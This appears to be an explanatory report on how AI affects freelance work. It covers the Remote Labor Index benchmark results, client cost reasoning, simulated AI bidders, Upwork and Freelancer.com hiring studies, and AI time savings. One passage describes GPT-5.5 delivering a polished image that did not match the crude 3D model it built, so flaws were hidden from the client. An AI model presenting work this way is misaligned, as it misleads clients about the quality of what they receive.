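Clients can replace freelancers outright only if AI can do the jobs. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether it can, using real freelance projects. The researchers came mainly from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. Scale AI says they chose freelance work because each project is self-contained and comes with a brief and a price.

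Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses material from 358 verified Upwork freelancers. The researchers started with 550 projects and kept 240. Each includes the client's brief and any files they provided, the freelancer's finished work, and the hours and price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average was 28.9 hours and about $630. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and include architecture, 3D models, animation, audio, graphic design and data analysis. The researchers excluded work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take months to judge, such as search engine optimisation.

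Three trained reviewers judge whether the AI's work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The majority view counts. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between reviewers, but this is not very impressive because reviewers who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time.

In the first results, from October 2025, an AI agent called Manus did best, producing acceptable work on 2.5% of projects, or about six out of 240. Among the failures, 46% were of poor quality, often amateurish or childlike, and 36% were incomplete, with files missing or videos cut short. Others had corrupt files, or showed a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The few successes mostly involved creating sound effects, separating vocals from music, designing logos and advertisements, writing reports and retrieving data.

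Scores have since risen very quickly. The table combines results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in mid-2026, with those from Anthropic's November 2026 comparison. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the Anthropic comparison.

| AI system | Developer | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | Manus | 2.5% |
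| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 (mid-2026) | Anthropic | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 21.3% |
| Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Anthropic | 41.3% |

An early figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 also circulated. It came from a test that American export controls had interrupted after 218 projects, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

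Better models account for only part of the increase. In 2025 each attempt had a budget of $30. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. It also provided more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it had no more objections or the money ran out. A shop owner who types the brief into a chatbot would get worse results.

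AI labour was also not always cheap on projects like these. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project and had 15.8% of its work accepted, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's price. The actual cost was lower because the researchers set the budget high enough that relatively few projects would reach it. But a client would still have had to review five or six attempts to find an acceptable one.

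Long projects were no safer from AI than short ones. In coding, tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern across these projects. AI can take minutes to produce digital art that would take a person hours, yet it struggled to transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

### Other tests of professional work

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, published in February 2025, was an earlier test of AI models on more than 1,400 freelance programming tasks from Upwork. The best model at the time failed most of them. The models tested are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

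Tests from 2026 cover salaried professions as well as freelance work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of them outright but earned 77.4% of the available marks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 has the highest score on these tasks, at 75.5%.

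*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave AI models some of its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and research planning, and marked the results as it would mark a colleague's. The highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In a later round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

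Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on tests like the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. This objection is weaker for freelancers than for employees, since many clients hire freelancers for self-contained tasks. It still partly applies, because benchmark tasks come with carefully prepared briefs, while many freelancers spend the first days of a job finding out what the client wants.

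### Why a client may stop hiring before AI can do the job

In autumn 2025, when the Ramp records end, the best AI system could complete one in forty of the index's projects. Firms had already cut back on freelancers by then, perhaps partly because they were buying simpler work than the projects in the index. The index leans towards design, video and 3D work, and chatbots could write usable short product descriptions long before AI could animate an advertisement. But clients may also drop freelancers from projects that AI would fail to complete.

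Reviewers for the index ask whether the AI's work is as good as the professional's. A client has a different question to answer, which is whether the professional's work is enough better to justify the fee. Let *V*ₕ be what the freelancer's version is worth to the client and *P* the fee. Let *V*ₐ be what the AI version is worth, *C* the cost of running the AI, and *T* the value of the time the client spends on instructions and corrections. The client is better off with AI when

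*V*ₐ − *C* − *T* > *V*ₕ − *P*

The kitchen shop was going to pay $200 for a 1,500-word buying guide. Suppose a professional's guide would bring in $500 of extra profit and a chatbot's only $380. The guide is roughly 2,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million tokens of output, so one draft costs about eight cents, and even fifty times as much drafting and reasoning costs about $4. If the owner spends an hour on it and values that hour at $40, she comes out $336 ahead with AI and $300 ahead with the freelancer. She chooses AI, even though a reviewer would fail its guide. If the freelancer charged $150, she would come out $350 ahead by hiring the freelancer instead.

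Clients may also need less than they used to order. One project in the index was to redraw an engagement ring with a different cut of stone and deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety judged Fable 5's ring much better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional, because of its crudely rounded prongs. A jeweller needs an accurate 3D model to cast the ring, but a customer who only wants to see whether a marquise stone would suit her may be content with a picture. She would not have needed the 3D model if pictures had been available separately.

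Some clients will accept worse work without knowing it. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator that did not match the crude 3D model GPT-5.5 had built. Only someone who opened the model could tell. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for human reviewers, partly because the judge could not operate the design software properly. A homeowner without that software would have similar trouble spotting faults, at least until a builder tried to work from the plans.

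Some clients do part of a project themselves. On Snorkel AI's test, the best model passed fewer than half of the tasks but collected more than three quarters of the marks, so almost half of the tasks it failed must have earned substantial partial credit. Half-finished work is useless to a client who can't complete it, but a marketing manager who can write may need only an hour to fix a draft. A firm that used to commission a script, a storyboard and an animation might now write the script with a chatbot and hire only the animator. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, which presents research with Upwork, describes clients combining tasks in new ways, and dividing projects differently could be one reason.

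Researchers have little direct evidence on how often clients make each of these choices, because spending records don't distinguish between them. The difference matters to freelancers because a client who settled for lower quality might return if the results disappoint customers, while one who found she never needed the full package probably won't.

Even after AI can match freelancers' work, a client who can't tell good work from bad, or doesn't want to spend an afternoon checking files, may keep paying someone to take responsibility for the result. A score of 41.3% on the index therefore doesn't mean clients will stop hiring for 41.3% of such projects.

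### AI agents as bidders

So far the client has been the one using AI, but AI agents could also compete for jobs directly. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* describes a simulated freelance market called AI-Work, which researchers at the University of Cambridge built to study how such agents would behave. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. The simulated clients can't see skill, so they choose by reputation and price, using the score

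*U* = *q*^0.6 × (*b*/*p*)^0.4

where *q* is the agent's reputation, *b* the posted budget and *p* its bid. Halving a bid multiplies the score by 1.32. That is enough to tie with a rival whose reputation is 59% higher, before the random variation that the researchers add to represent clients' individual tastes.

Eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed for 16 jobs in each of 100 rounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B bid the lowest, with winning bids averaging 55% of the posted budget. It won 93% of the jobs it bid for and earned the most, $727 on average. GPT-5 bid 74% of the budget and won 59% of the jobs it bid for, but earned nearly as much, $703.

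When the researchers let agents see the previous round's winning prices, bids fell and stayed lower, and agents spent less time training. Agents spent more time training when their pay was linked to the quality of their work. Jobs also became concentrated among a few agents, because a highly rated agent can do several at once. This concentration was much weaker when the market had many kinds of work, each with its own reputation score.

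The main experiments simulated the work, using a number for each agent's skill to determine how well it did a job. The results are therefore about bidding and don't show whether AI could satisfy a client. There were also no human bidders, who would have to make a living from the jobs they won, while an agent's owner would only have to cover the cost of running the model.

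## Do clients now choose more by price?

Clients on Upwork seem to have moved some of their hiring towards cheaper freelancers in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. The shift became clear only in the year to March 2026, and the evidence for it is still fairly weak. On Freelancer.com, clients hiring programmers in 2024 cared about price as much as they had before ChatGPT and relied more on reputation. The few researchers who have measured whether AI has lowered freelancers' rates found small changes or none.

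### How skill could lose its value

Labour is commoditised when clients treat workers as interchangeable and choose more by price. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, describe how technology could bring this about. In their model, a job consists of many tasks. The worker's skill decides how well some of them turn out, while the employer's technology fixes the quality of the rest, whoever does them. Good coffee used to depend on the barista, but an espresso machine makes much the same cup for everyone. If *s* is the share of tasks that technology has standardised, *z* the quality of the technology and *ω* the worker's skill, the job's output is

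*A* = *z*^*s* × *ω*^(1 − *s*)

If one worker is twice as skilled as another, she produces twice as much when no tasks are standardised, 41% more when half are, and only 7% more when nine tenths are. In that last case, an employer would have little reason to pay extra for her. The job would be commoditised but not automated, because somebody would still have to do it.

Fukui and colleagues built the model to explain low pay in services such as retail, and their result on wages depends on jobs being long-lasting. A chain with a permanent position to fill can pay less if almost anyone could do the job. When they changed the model so that an unfilled position was worth nothing to the employer, standardisation raised the workers' share of output instead of lowering it. Most freelance contracts end on delivery, so the wage result doesn't apply to them directly, though the idea that differences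 in skill come to matter less still does.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, apply that idea to freelancers. They cite several experiments in which AI improved weaker performers' work more than stronger performers'. Suppose the kitchen shop can hire an experienced writer for $200 or a beginner for $90. Before fees, the experienced writer's buying guide would bring in $500 of extra profit and the beginner's $350, so the shop would net $300 with the experienced writer or $260 with the beginner. If both writers start using AI, their guides would bring in $520 and $450. The shop would then make $40 more by hiring the beginner, and the experienced writer would have to charge less than $160 to win the job.

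AI may also increase the number of beginners. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, argue that it lowers the expertise people need to enter an occupation, which enlarges the pool of potential workers. Their model covers occupations in general, but freelance platforms are easy for newcomers to try.

If the theory is right, freelancers with strong records should lose some of their advantage in work exposed to AI, and clients should move towards cheaper freelancers.

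### Predicting who gets hired on Upwork

Siddiq and Zhang collected all 201,857 searchable Upwork profiles in March 2026. They kept the 49,610 freelancers who had listed a job category and started at least one contract in 2022. They then studied these freelancers' 2.26 million contracts from the start of 2021 to March 2026. In each quarter, more than half of these freelancers started no contract.

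They sorted what a client can see on a profile into four blocks.

| Block | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Self-presentation | Title, description, skill tags, country |
| Credentials | Education, employment history, portfolio |
| Reputation | Past contracts, client feedback, ratings, badges |
| Price | Posted hourly rate |

Most of this is text, so they used a language model to convert each passage into a list of numbers, with similar passages getting similar lists. For each quarter, they then fitted a model that uses the four blocks to predict how many contracts a freelancer will start. The predictions accounted for about a third of the variation between freelancers.

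They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, to divide each prediction among the blocks. A simplified model might have only two blocks, reputation and price. With no information about a freelancer, it predicts the average of 2 contracts. It predicts 3 from her reputation alone, 2.4 from her price alone, and 3.2 from both. Reputation adds 1 when it comes first and 0.8 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.9. Price adds 0.4 or 0.2, for an average of 0.3. The two values add up to 1.2, the difference between 3.2 and 2. With four blocks there are 16 combinations to fit, but the principle is the same.

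Finally, Siddiq and Zhang used a difference-in-differences design to compare more and less exposed work before and after ChatGPT. They measured exposure with a version of the score by Eloundou and colleagues that counts only tasks a language model could speed up without extra software. Translation has the highest score, 0.8, followed by various kinds of writing at a little over 0.6. Accounting scores 0.2, software development 0.05 and audio production 0. The results below compare translation with work that has no exposure.

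| | Since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-presentation | −2.8% | −3.9% |
| Credentials | −2.4% | −3.2% |
| Reputation | −2.9% | −3.5% |
| These three together | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |

Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients hiring for exposed work now give less weight to skills and experience and more to price. The pattern held when they used other prediction methods and another language model.

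### What a 7.8% fall in importance means

The figure means that the three blocks together now predict about 7.8% fewer contracts for a translator than they used to, relative to someone in unexposed work. Shapley values here are in units of predicted contracts and can be positive or negative, so the figure does not mean that clients pay 7.8% less attention to a translator's record.

Some of that fall was unavoidable, because the four values have to add up to the predicted number of contracts, and translators were getting fewer contracts. On the study's logarithmic scale, three values fell by a total of 0.082 and the value for price rose by 0.011. The net fall of 0.071 is almost the same as the fall in contracts, 0.073. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this and argue that the informative part is how the fall was divided. The three values describing the person fell by similar amounts, while the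 value for price rose even though the total was shrinking.

One weakness in that argument is that a freelancer's title, employment history and past contracts also reveal their occupation. When Siddiq and Zhang matched each freelancer with the one whose self-presentation was most similar, the two worked in the same broad category 57.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for random pairs. If translators lose work, the model can therefore predict fewer contracts for profiles that mention translation, even if clients choose between translators just as they did before. An hourly rate reveals much less about occupation, so this effect would be much smaller for price.

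The rise in the importance of price is open to a similar doubt. Across Upwork, the gap in contracts between more expensive and cheaper freelancers narrowed over the period. If translators and writers charge less than the average freelancer, this general change would have made price matter more in their work even if AI had no special effect.

Price was also moving slightly differently in exposed work before ChatGPT came out, but the earlier movements were typically only about a seventh as large as the later change. Siddiq and Zhang also ran a stricter check. All the freelancers in a category share one exposure score, so a bad year for translators that had nothing to do with AI would appear in thousands of records and look like strong evidence of an AI effect. The researchers randomly shuffled the scores among the 102 job categories 2,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. About 6%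 of the shuffles produced a change in price as large as the real one, but none produced changes as large as the real ones in all four blocks together.

### Did work move to cheaper freelancers?

Price could become a better predictor of hiring for two opposite reasons. Clients might be looking for bargains, or they might be treating a high rate as a sign of quality now that they trust other signs less. To see which freelancers gained, Siddiq and Zhang split the sample at the median posted rate and measured whether the gap in contracts between the higher-priced and lower-priced halves changed more in work exposed to AI.

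Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the gap moved in favour of cheaper freelancers by 0.033 on the logarithmic scale, or about 3%, which is not statistically significant. In the last four quarters it moved by 0.082, or about 8%. This change is significant by the usual test, but in the shuffling test 12.4% of random assignments produced a change at least as large.

They ran the same comparison for the half of freelancers whose skills, experience and reputation had predicted the most work before ChatGPT. This group's advantage shrank by about 6% over the whole period and 10% in the final year, relative to unexposed work. Shuffling produced a change as large as the final year's in 16.7% of cases. Only 0.5% of shuffles matched both final-year results, so the two together are better evidence than either alone.

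The result for strong freelancers is probably too large, because they were also the busiest. If every freelancer in a category lost 10% of their contracts, one who averaged three a quarter would lose 0.078 on the study's scale, and one who averaged half a contract would lose 0.034. The gap between them would narrow by 0.044 even though clients had cut both by the same percentage. This matters much less for the price result, because more expensive freelancers were only somewhat busier than cheaper ones.

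Siddiq and Zhang took each freelancer's rate from her profile in March 2026 because Upwork's past posted rates were not available. The study can therefore show whether work moved towards freelancers whose March 2026 rates were low, but not whether freelancers lowered their rates. For example, if a client buys six hours of work at $50 and four at $20, the average is $38 an hour. If the client later buys four hours at $50 and six at $20, the average drops to $32, even though no freelancer has changed her rate.

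The reverse mistake is also possible. A translator who cut her rate from $40 to $25 in 2024, and won more work because of it, would count as cheap from 2021 onwards. Her success would look like clients switching to a cheaper rival, when she had in fact cut her own price. Such cases are probably rare. The researchers could see what clients actually paid only for hourly contracts, and in those, freelancers who were expensive in 2026 had mostly been expensive before ChatGPT. A typical freelancer's hourly pay varied by about $8 over the years, while posted rates varied by about $46 between freelancers. Still, $8 is a big change for someone who charges $25.

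The study could miss some price competition. Its sample excludes anyone without a contract in 2022, such as a beginner who joined in 2024 and won work by charging half the usual rate. If newcomers tend to charge less, the true shift is larger than the estimate. Logo and graphic design also have an exposure score of zero, because the score covers language models but not image generators. Some freelancers report that logo prices have collapsed, but the study counts their work in the unexposed comparison group.

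Siddiq and Zhang also observed freelancers, not individual clients. Demand could have shifted because clients' preferences changed or because different clients were hiring. If firms that used to pay for the best translators now do the work in-house with AI, while clients looking for low rates stay on Upwork, the average hire becomes cheaper even though no client has become more sensitive to price.

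### When anyone can send a good proposal

Clients may rely less on what freelancers write about themselves because AI can write it. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. Their data included every bid and proposal, and which applicant the client chose. All the jobs had a fixed price and a budget between $30 and $250.

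The researchers asked a language model to score proposals on questions such as whether the applicant had read the job description and understood the goal. Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Applicants at that time spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the job description and writing, but those who spent longer wrote better-tailored proposals and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. So a tailored proposal was a useful sign of a conscientious worker.

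In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave paying members a tool that writes a proposal in one click. By spring 2024, proposals written with the tool scored more than twice the pre-ChatGPT average for tailoring to the job. Among these proposals, the best-tailored tended to come from people who had spent the least time on them, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a job would go well. Clients seem to have noticed, and the value they placed on a better proposal fell to about $15.

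Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined the tool's launch more closely, using 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. After the launch, the link between a tailored cover letter and a reply from the client weakened by 52%. Clients could not tell which letters were written with the tool, so freelancers who wrote their own also lost some of the benefit. The link weakened more among clients who had recently hired for similar work.

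Freelancers who had written generic letters gained the most from the tool. Most users sent its drafts with little or no editing, though those who spent more time on a draft were more likely to win the job. In experiments that Siddiq and Zhang cite, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright similarly found that AI made cover letters by experts and non-experts look more alike, and that people choosing between them made more mistakes.

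Clients may choose by price if they have no other way to compare freelancers. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, average pay fell by 5%. Clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This shift in hiring happened partly because able freelancers tended to need higher fees to make a job worthwhile, so they could not match the lowest bids. The researchers fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, so these figures are predictions about one effect of AI, not observed changes.

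Clients on Freelancer.com came to give more weight to reputation, while the weight they gave to price hardly changed. Galdin and Silbert's estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation was worth as much to clients as a bid about $28 lower before ChatGPT and $46 lower in spring 2024. Cutting a bid by $10 raised an applicant's odds of being hired by about 11% in both periods. Cui and colleagues likewise found that the link between reputation and replies grew by 22% after the tool's launch.

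This conflicts with the Upwork result, in which price became more important and reputation less so. Timing could explain part of the difference, because the Freelancer.com data end in July 2024 and the clearest shift to cheaper freelancers on Upwork came after March 2025. The type of work also differs. Coding is only slightly or moderately exposed to AI on the score that Siddiq and Zhang used, and they found the largest effects in translation and writing. A client may be happy with any competent translator who has AI but still want a programmer with a record of finishing jobs.

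The Freelancer.com evidence is more direct where the studies disagree about what clients value, because it comes from choices between real applicants with known bids. But it has no comparison group of work that AI barely affects, so it can't show whether the same change was happening there.

### Have bids and fees fallen?

Galdin and Silbert's records are some of the best available evidence on prices because they include how much freelancers asked for and how much the winners got.

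| | January 2021 to November 2022 | December 2022 to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications from people never hired before | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| Average bid | $149 | $143 |
| Average winning bid | $113 | $108 |
| Median winning bid | $100 | $100 |
| Hires in which the lowest bid won | 23.7% | 16.4% |

Competition more than doubled. Clients in this sample posted about 1,400 jobs a month in both periods, but freelancers sent far more applications, as one would expect once a proposal takes a single click.

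Average bids and average winning bids both fell by only 4% to 5%, and the typical winning bid stayed at $100. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the real fall was larger, and there is no comparison group to show how much of it AI caused. The sample also includes only jobs with budgets between $30 and $250. If clients began offering $20 for work that used to cost $40, those jobs would drop out of the data and the average would not reflect the cut. The fall in the average winning bid is close to the simulated fall of 5%, but given these limits, the match may be a coincidence.

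With twice as many applicants, any single bidder is less likely to win, including the cheapest. So the fact that the lowest bidder won less often doesn't necessarily mean that clients had become less interested in price.

Cui and colleagues found no change around the launch of the writing tool in either bids or the amounts clients paid. They consider this finding preliminary because their data cover only the first five months.

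None of these studies includes an equivalent series for writing, translation or design, where the theory predicts the largest falls. Siddiq and Zhang had data on hourly rates actually paid up to 2026, but they used it to check how stable each freelancer's rate was and did not estimate AI's effect on pay. Chin and colleagues compared posted rates on Upwork for AI-related and other jobs and found a difference of only about 1.5% within the same kind of work, but this comparison does not measure how rates have changed over time.

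Average fees can also hide a fall in rates when the mix of jobs changes. Chin and colleagues cite research by Yiu and others, who found that freelancers in work exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts. Such moves could raise the average fee even as the price of each kind of work fell.

### Competition from lower-cost countries

AI could help freelancers in poorer countries undercut those in richer ones. A capable programmer in Pakistan whose English used to put clients off can now use AI to write fluent proposals and messages, and still charge less than a rival in London. Graham and colleagues' interviews show that differences in living costs were already pushing prices down a decade before ChatGPT.

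None of the studies described here tests whether AI has strengthened this effect. There is no obvious sign of it in Galdin and Silbert's data on applicants' countries. Freelancers from India and Pakistan made up about half of their sample before ChatGPT and about 42% afterwards, so the growth in applicants came disproportionately from other countries. But these are shares of applicants, not of people hired, so freelancers from lower-cost countries could be winning more jobs even if they make up a smaller share of applicants.

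The platform's records contain each applicant's country, bid and proposal, so researchers could test this directly. They would need to check whether clients have become more willing to choose a lower bid from abroad over a higher one from their own country, and whether the change is largest for applicants whose written English was weakest before AI.

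## What happens to deadlines and fees when AI makes the work faster?

A freelancer who bills by the hour loses income as soon as AI shortens a job. One on a fixed fee at first earns the same money in less time, but that gain can disappear once the client notices and asks for earlier delivery or a lower price. Freelancers in several countries describe such requests, though the surveys so far don't show how common they are. In experiments, people also paid workers less when they knew AI had helped, which gives freelancers a reason not to disclose that they use it.

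### One job under hourly and fixed-fee billing

Suppose a designer charges $50 an hour for a job that takes ten hours, and spends three unpaid hours winning it. She earns $500 for 13 hours, or about $38 an hour. AI then cuts the work to five hours, but winning the job still takes three.

| | Hours of work | Unpaid hours | Income from the job | Effective hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 3 | $500 | $38 |
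| With AI, billed at $50 an hour | 5 | 3 | $250 | $31 |
| With AI, fixed fee of $500 | 5 | 3 | $500 | $63 |
| With AI, fixed fee cut to $300 | 5 | 3 | $300 | $38 |

When a freelancer bills by the hour, the client gets the whole saving from faster work. The designer could raise her rate, but she would need to charge about $62 an hour to restore her effective pay and $100 an hour to still earn $500. Clients see posted rates side by side, so she may lose jobs if she charges more.

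On a fixed fee, she keeps the time she saves until the client learns that the work is faster. He may notice that a job due on Friday arrives on Wednesday, or he may try the same tools himself. Next time he asks for Wednesday, and perhaps for a lower fee. At $300 she earns about as much per hour as she did before AI, but $200 less per job. She now needs five jobs to earn the $1,500 that three used to bring in. Five jobs take 40 hours where three took 39, so she has the time, but it is hard to find two more jobs when clients are posting fewer.

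If *F* is the old fee, *w* the hours of work, *u* the unpaid hours and *s* the share of the work that AI saves, the fee that leaves her effective hourly pay unchanged is

*F*′ = *F* × [(1 − *s*)*w* + *u*] / (*w* + *u*)

For the designer this comes to $308, a cut of 38%. A client who thinks half the work should mean half the fee will offer $250, which leaves the designer worse off per hour than before AI, because her unpaid hours haven't shrunk. Some clients do think this way. *"Just Use ChatGPT"... Japanese Freelance Writers Facing Wage Cuts* (The Asia Business Daily, August 2023) described a woman contracted to write articles for a medical institution's website. Her client asked her to halve her fee because she would be using ChatGPT anyway.

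Unpaid hours also take up a larger share of the job when paid work gets faster but tasks such as chasing an unpaid invoice take about as long as they did in 2022. In the example, they rise from 23% of the designer's time to 38%. *The Freelancer Freedom Index 2026* (Turquay, 2026) reports that 397 freelancers lost an average of 204 hours a year to administration, and that AI had sped up their creative work but barely sped up their paperwork. The survey comes from Smallpdf, which sells document software and benefits if paperwork looks like a big problem.

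### How much time does AI save?

Few measured savings are as large as the 50% in the example. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) cites two of the best-known studies. In Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment, college-educated professionals finished writing tasks in 40% less time with ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose by 18%. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that an AI assistant made customer-support agents 15% more productive on average, with the largest gains among less experienced agents. If productivity means output per hour, an hour-long task would take about 52 minutes.

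A University of Copenhagen study of 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces found that most saved only about 3% of their time, according to Mediabistro. Becker and colleagues (2025), cited in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI.

The table applies each result to the designer's ten-hour job, with her three unpaid hours included in the pay figures.

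| Study | Change in time | Ten-hour job takes | Pay per hour at $500 | Pay per hour at $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | −40% | 6 hours | $56 | $33 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | −13% | 8.7 hours | $43 | $26 |
| University of Copenhagen | −3% | 9.7 hours | $39 | $24 |
| Becker and colleagues | +19% | 11.9 hours | $34 | $20 |

At $300, she earns less than her original $38 an hour in every row. If a client believes AI has halved the work and halves the fee, she loses the most when AI has saved little time. She knows how long the job took, but she may find it hard to convince a client who has just watched a chatbot write a page in ten seconds.

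These studies are an imperfect guide to freelance work in late 2026. None of them is about freelancers. The Danish figure probably reflects whole jobs, including meetings and other tasks that AI barely shortens, whereas a freelancer may sell only the part that AI does quickly. Becker and colleagues tested tools from early 2025, and coding agents have improved so much since then that the 19% slowdown is surely out of date. Simple design work may have sped up far more than any of these averages. A Bangladeshi designer told Hasan that AI can create a logo in at most 15 minutes, a job that used to take him and his colleagues three to five days. The 15 minutes covers only producing the image, though, and a paid job also includes understanding the client and making revisions.

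### The time it takes to check

A study can also overstate the time saved if it stops measuring too soon. *Counting the Bandages* argues that researchers should compare two complete workflows, one with AI and one without, and follow each until somebody uses the result. If they stop earlier, a freelancer who skips the checking can seem very fast even if the client later finds a mistake.

The paper models this choice using search theory. The longer a worker looks for errors, the fewer remain, so at some point another minute of checking costs more than it is worth. A worker who trusts the AI too much stops before that point. If she over-trusts it by a factor *m*, and finding an error that is there takes κ minutes on average, she loses

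κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

minutes overall. Say κ is 20 minutes and she thinks errors are a third as common as they are, so *m* is 3. She spends about 22 minutes less on checking, but the errors she misses cost the equivalent of 40 minutes more, for a net loss of 18. The paper's only experiment used an AI model as the reviewer, so it doesn't show how freelancers behave. The AI reviewer did work faster and let more through when it trusted the drafts too much.

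When AI makes mistakes on a fixed-fee job, the freelancer usually ends up with unpaid revisions or a poor rating. In *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026), Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues asked 71 Upwork freelancers how AI had affected their work. Ten mentioned problems with the quality of its output, including one who had wasted time on answers full of invented facts. Shorter deadlines make this problem worse because checking is the easiest step to skip when a job is late.

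### Do clients want the work sooner?

In the same survey, 13 of the 71 freelancers (18%) wrote that clients now expect faster and cheaper work because they assume AI can replace human expertise. This is only a rough indication of how many freelancers face shorter deadlines. The question was open-ended and did not ask about deadlines, so others may have had the same experience without mentioning it. Imteyaz and colleagues also recruited only people who used AI to learn new skills, and counted demands for speed and lower prices together.

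For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed another 100, and 79% said they used AI in their work. Many said they needed it to deliver acceptable work as fast as clients expected. They said clients cared more about getting the work on time than about how freelancers did it. Some feared falling behind without AI, or losing jobs to people overseas who charged half their rate.

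Freelancers also take a tight deadline as permission to use AI. One said that a client who wants 500 spreadsheet tasks by next Wednesday is clearly allowing it. If she meets the deadline, the client has no reason to allow more time for the next batch. But rush jobs don't prove by themselves that AI has shortened deadlines, since the Filipino transcriber Jean already had only two to four hours for each transcript a decade ago.

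The largest survey to mention deadlines is an online questionnaire by the Freelance League of Japan, which 24,991 people answered. About 12% of them had lost income to generative AI over the past year, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. This group commonly described clients pushing for shorter deadlines and lower fees, and often requiring AI tools. The Decoder doesn't give the number who reported shorter deadlines, and people who had lost income probably had more demanding clients than those who hadn't. The results also mostly concern artists, since 71% of respondents drew for a living, according to Automaton's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat" to their livelihood*.

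Some clients change the job as well as the timetable. Four of Hasan's 30 Bangladeshi interviewees described new client expectations. One designer said clients send her AI-generated ideas as the brief, which she has to redo. A web developer said clients often build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI and get stuck, and that finishing it takes a fairly senior developer. The remaining third is the part AI couldn't do, but these clients may expect it to take a third of the time a whole project would.

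Other clients require copywriters to use AI. In ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026), 35% of 573 copywriters said that a client, colleague or employer obliged them to use it, nearly double the figure a year earlier. The figure combines freelancers and employees, and it doesn't show whether deadlines got shorter, though a client who insists on AI presumably expects some benefit from it.

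Adobe's *How AI is redistributing creative work* (2026) makes the most dramatic claim about timing. It reports that practitioners say pitch deadlines have shrunk from weeks to days. Adobe sells AI tools to these practitioners, so it gains if they feel they can't keep up without such tools. A pitch is also an attempt to win work, so shorter pitch deadlines don't necessarily mean less time for the job itself.

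These accounts make it likely that some clients now expect faster work because of AI. None of the studies compares the deadlines clients set for the same kind of job before and after AI arrived, so the size of the change is unknown.

### Who keeps the saved time?

Freelancers doing small programming jobs seem to have kept much of the gain from faster work at first. Galdin and Silbert studied fixed-price coding jobs on Freelancer.com and found that the average winning bid fell by only about 4% after ChatGPT's release. If AI shortened those jobs by more than that, the freelancers who won them earned more per hour, at least until mid-2024.

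But applications per job more than doubled over the same period, so the average applicant had to send more than twice as many to win one job. Suppose the designer's unpaid hours double from three to six. The client still pays her $500 for five hours' work, but her effective pay falls from $63 to $45 an hour, so competition has erased most of her gain. One-click proposal tools reduce these unpaid hours.

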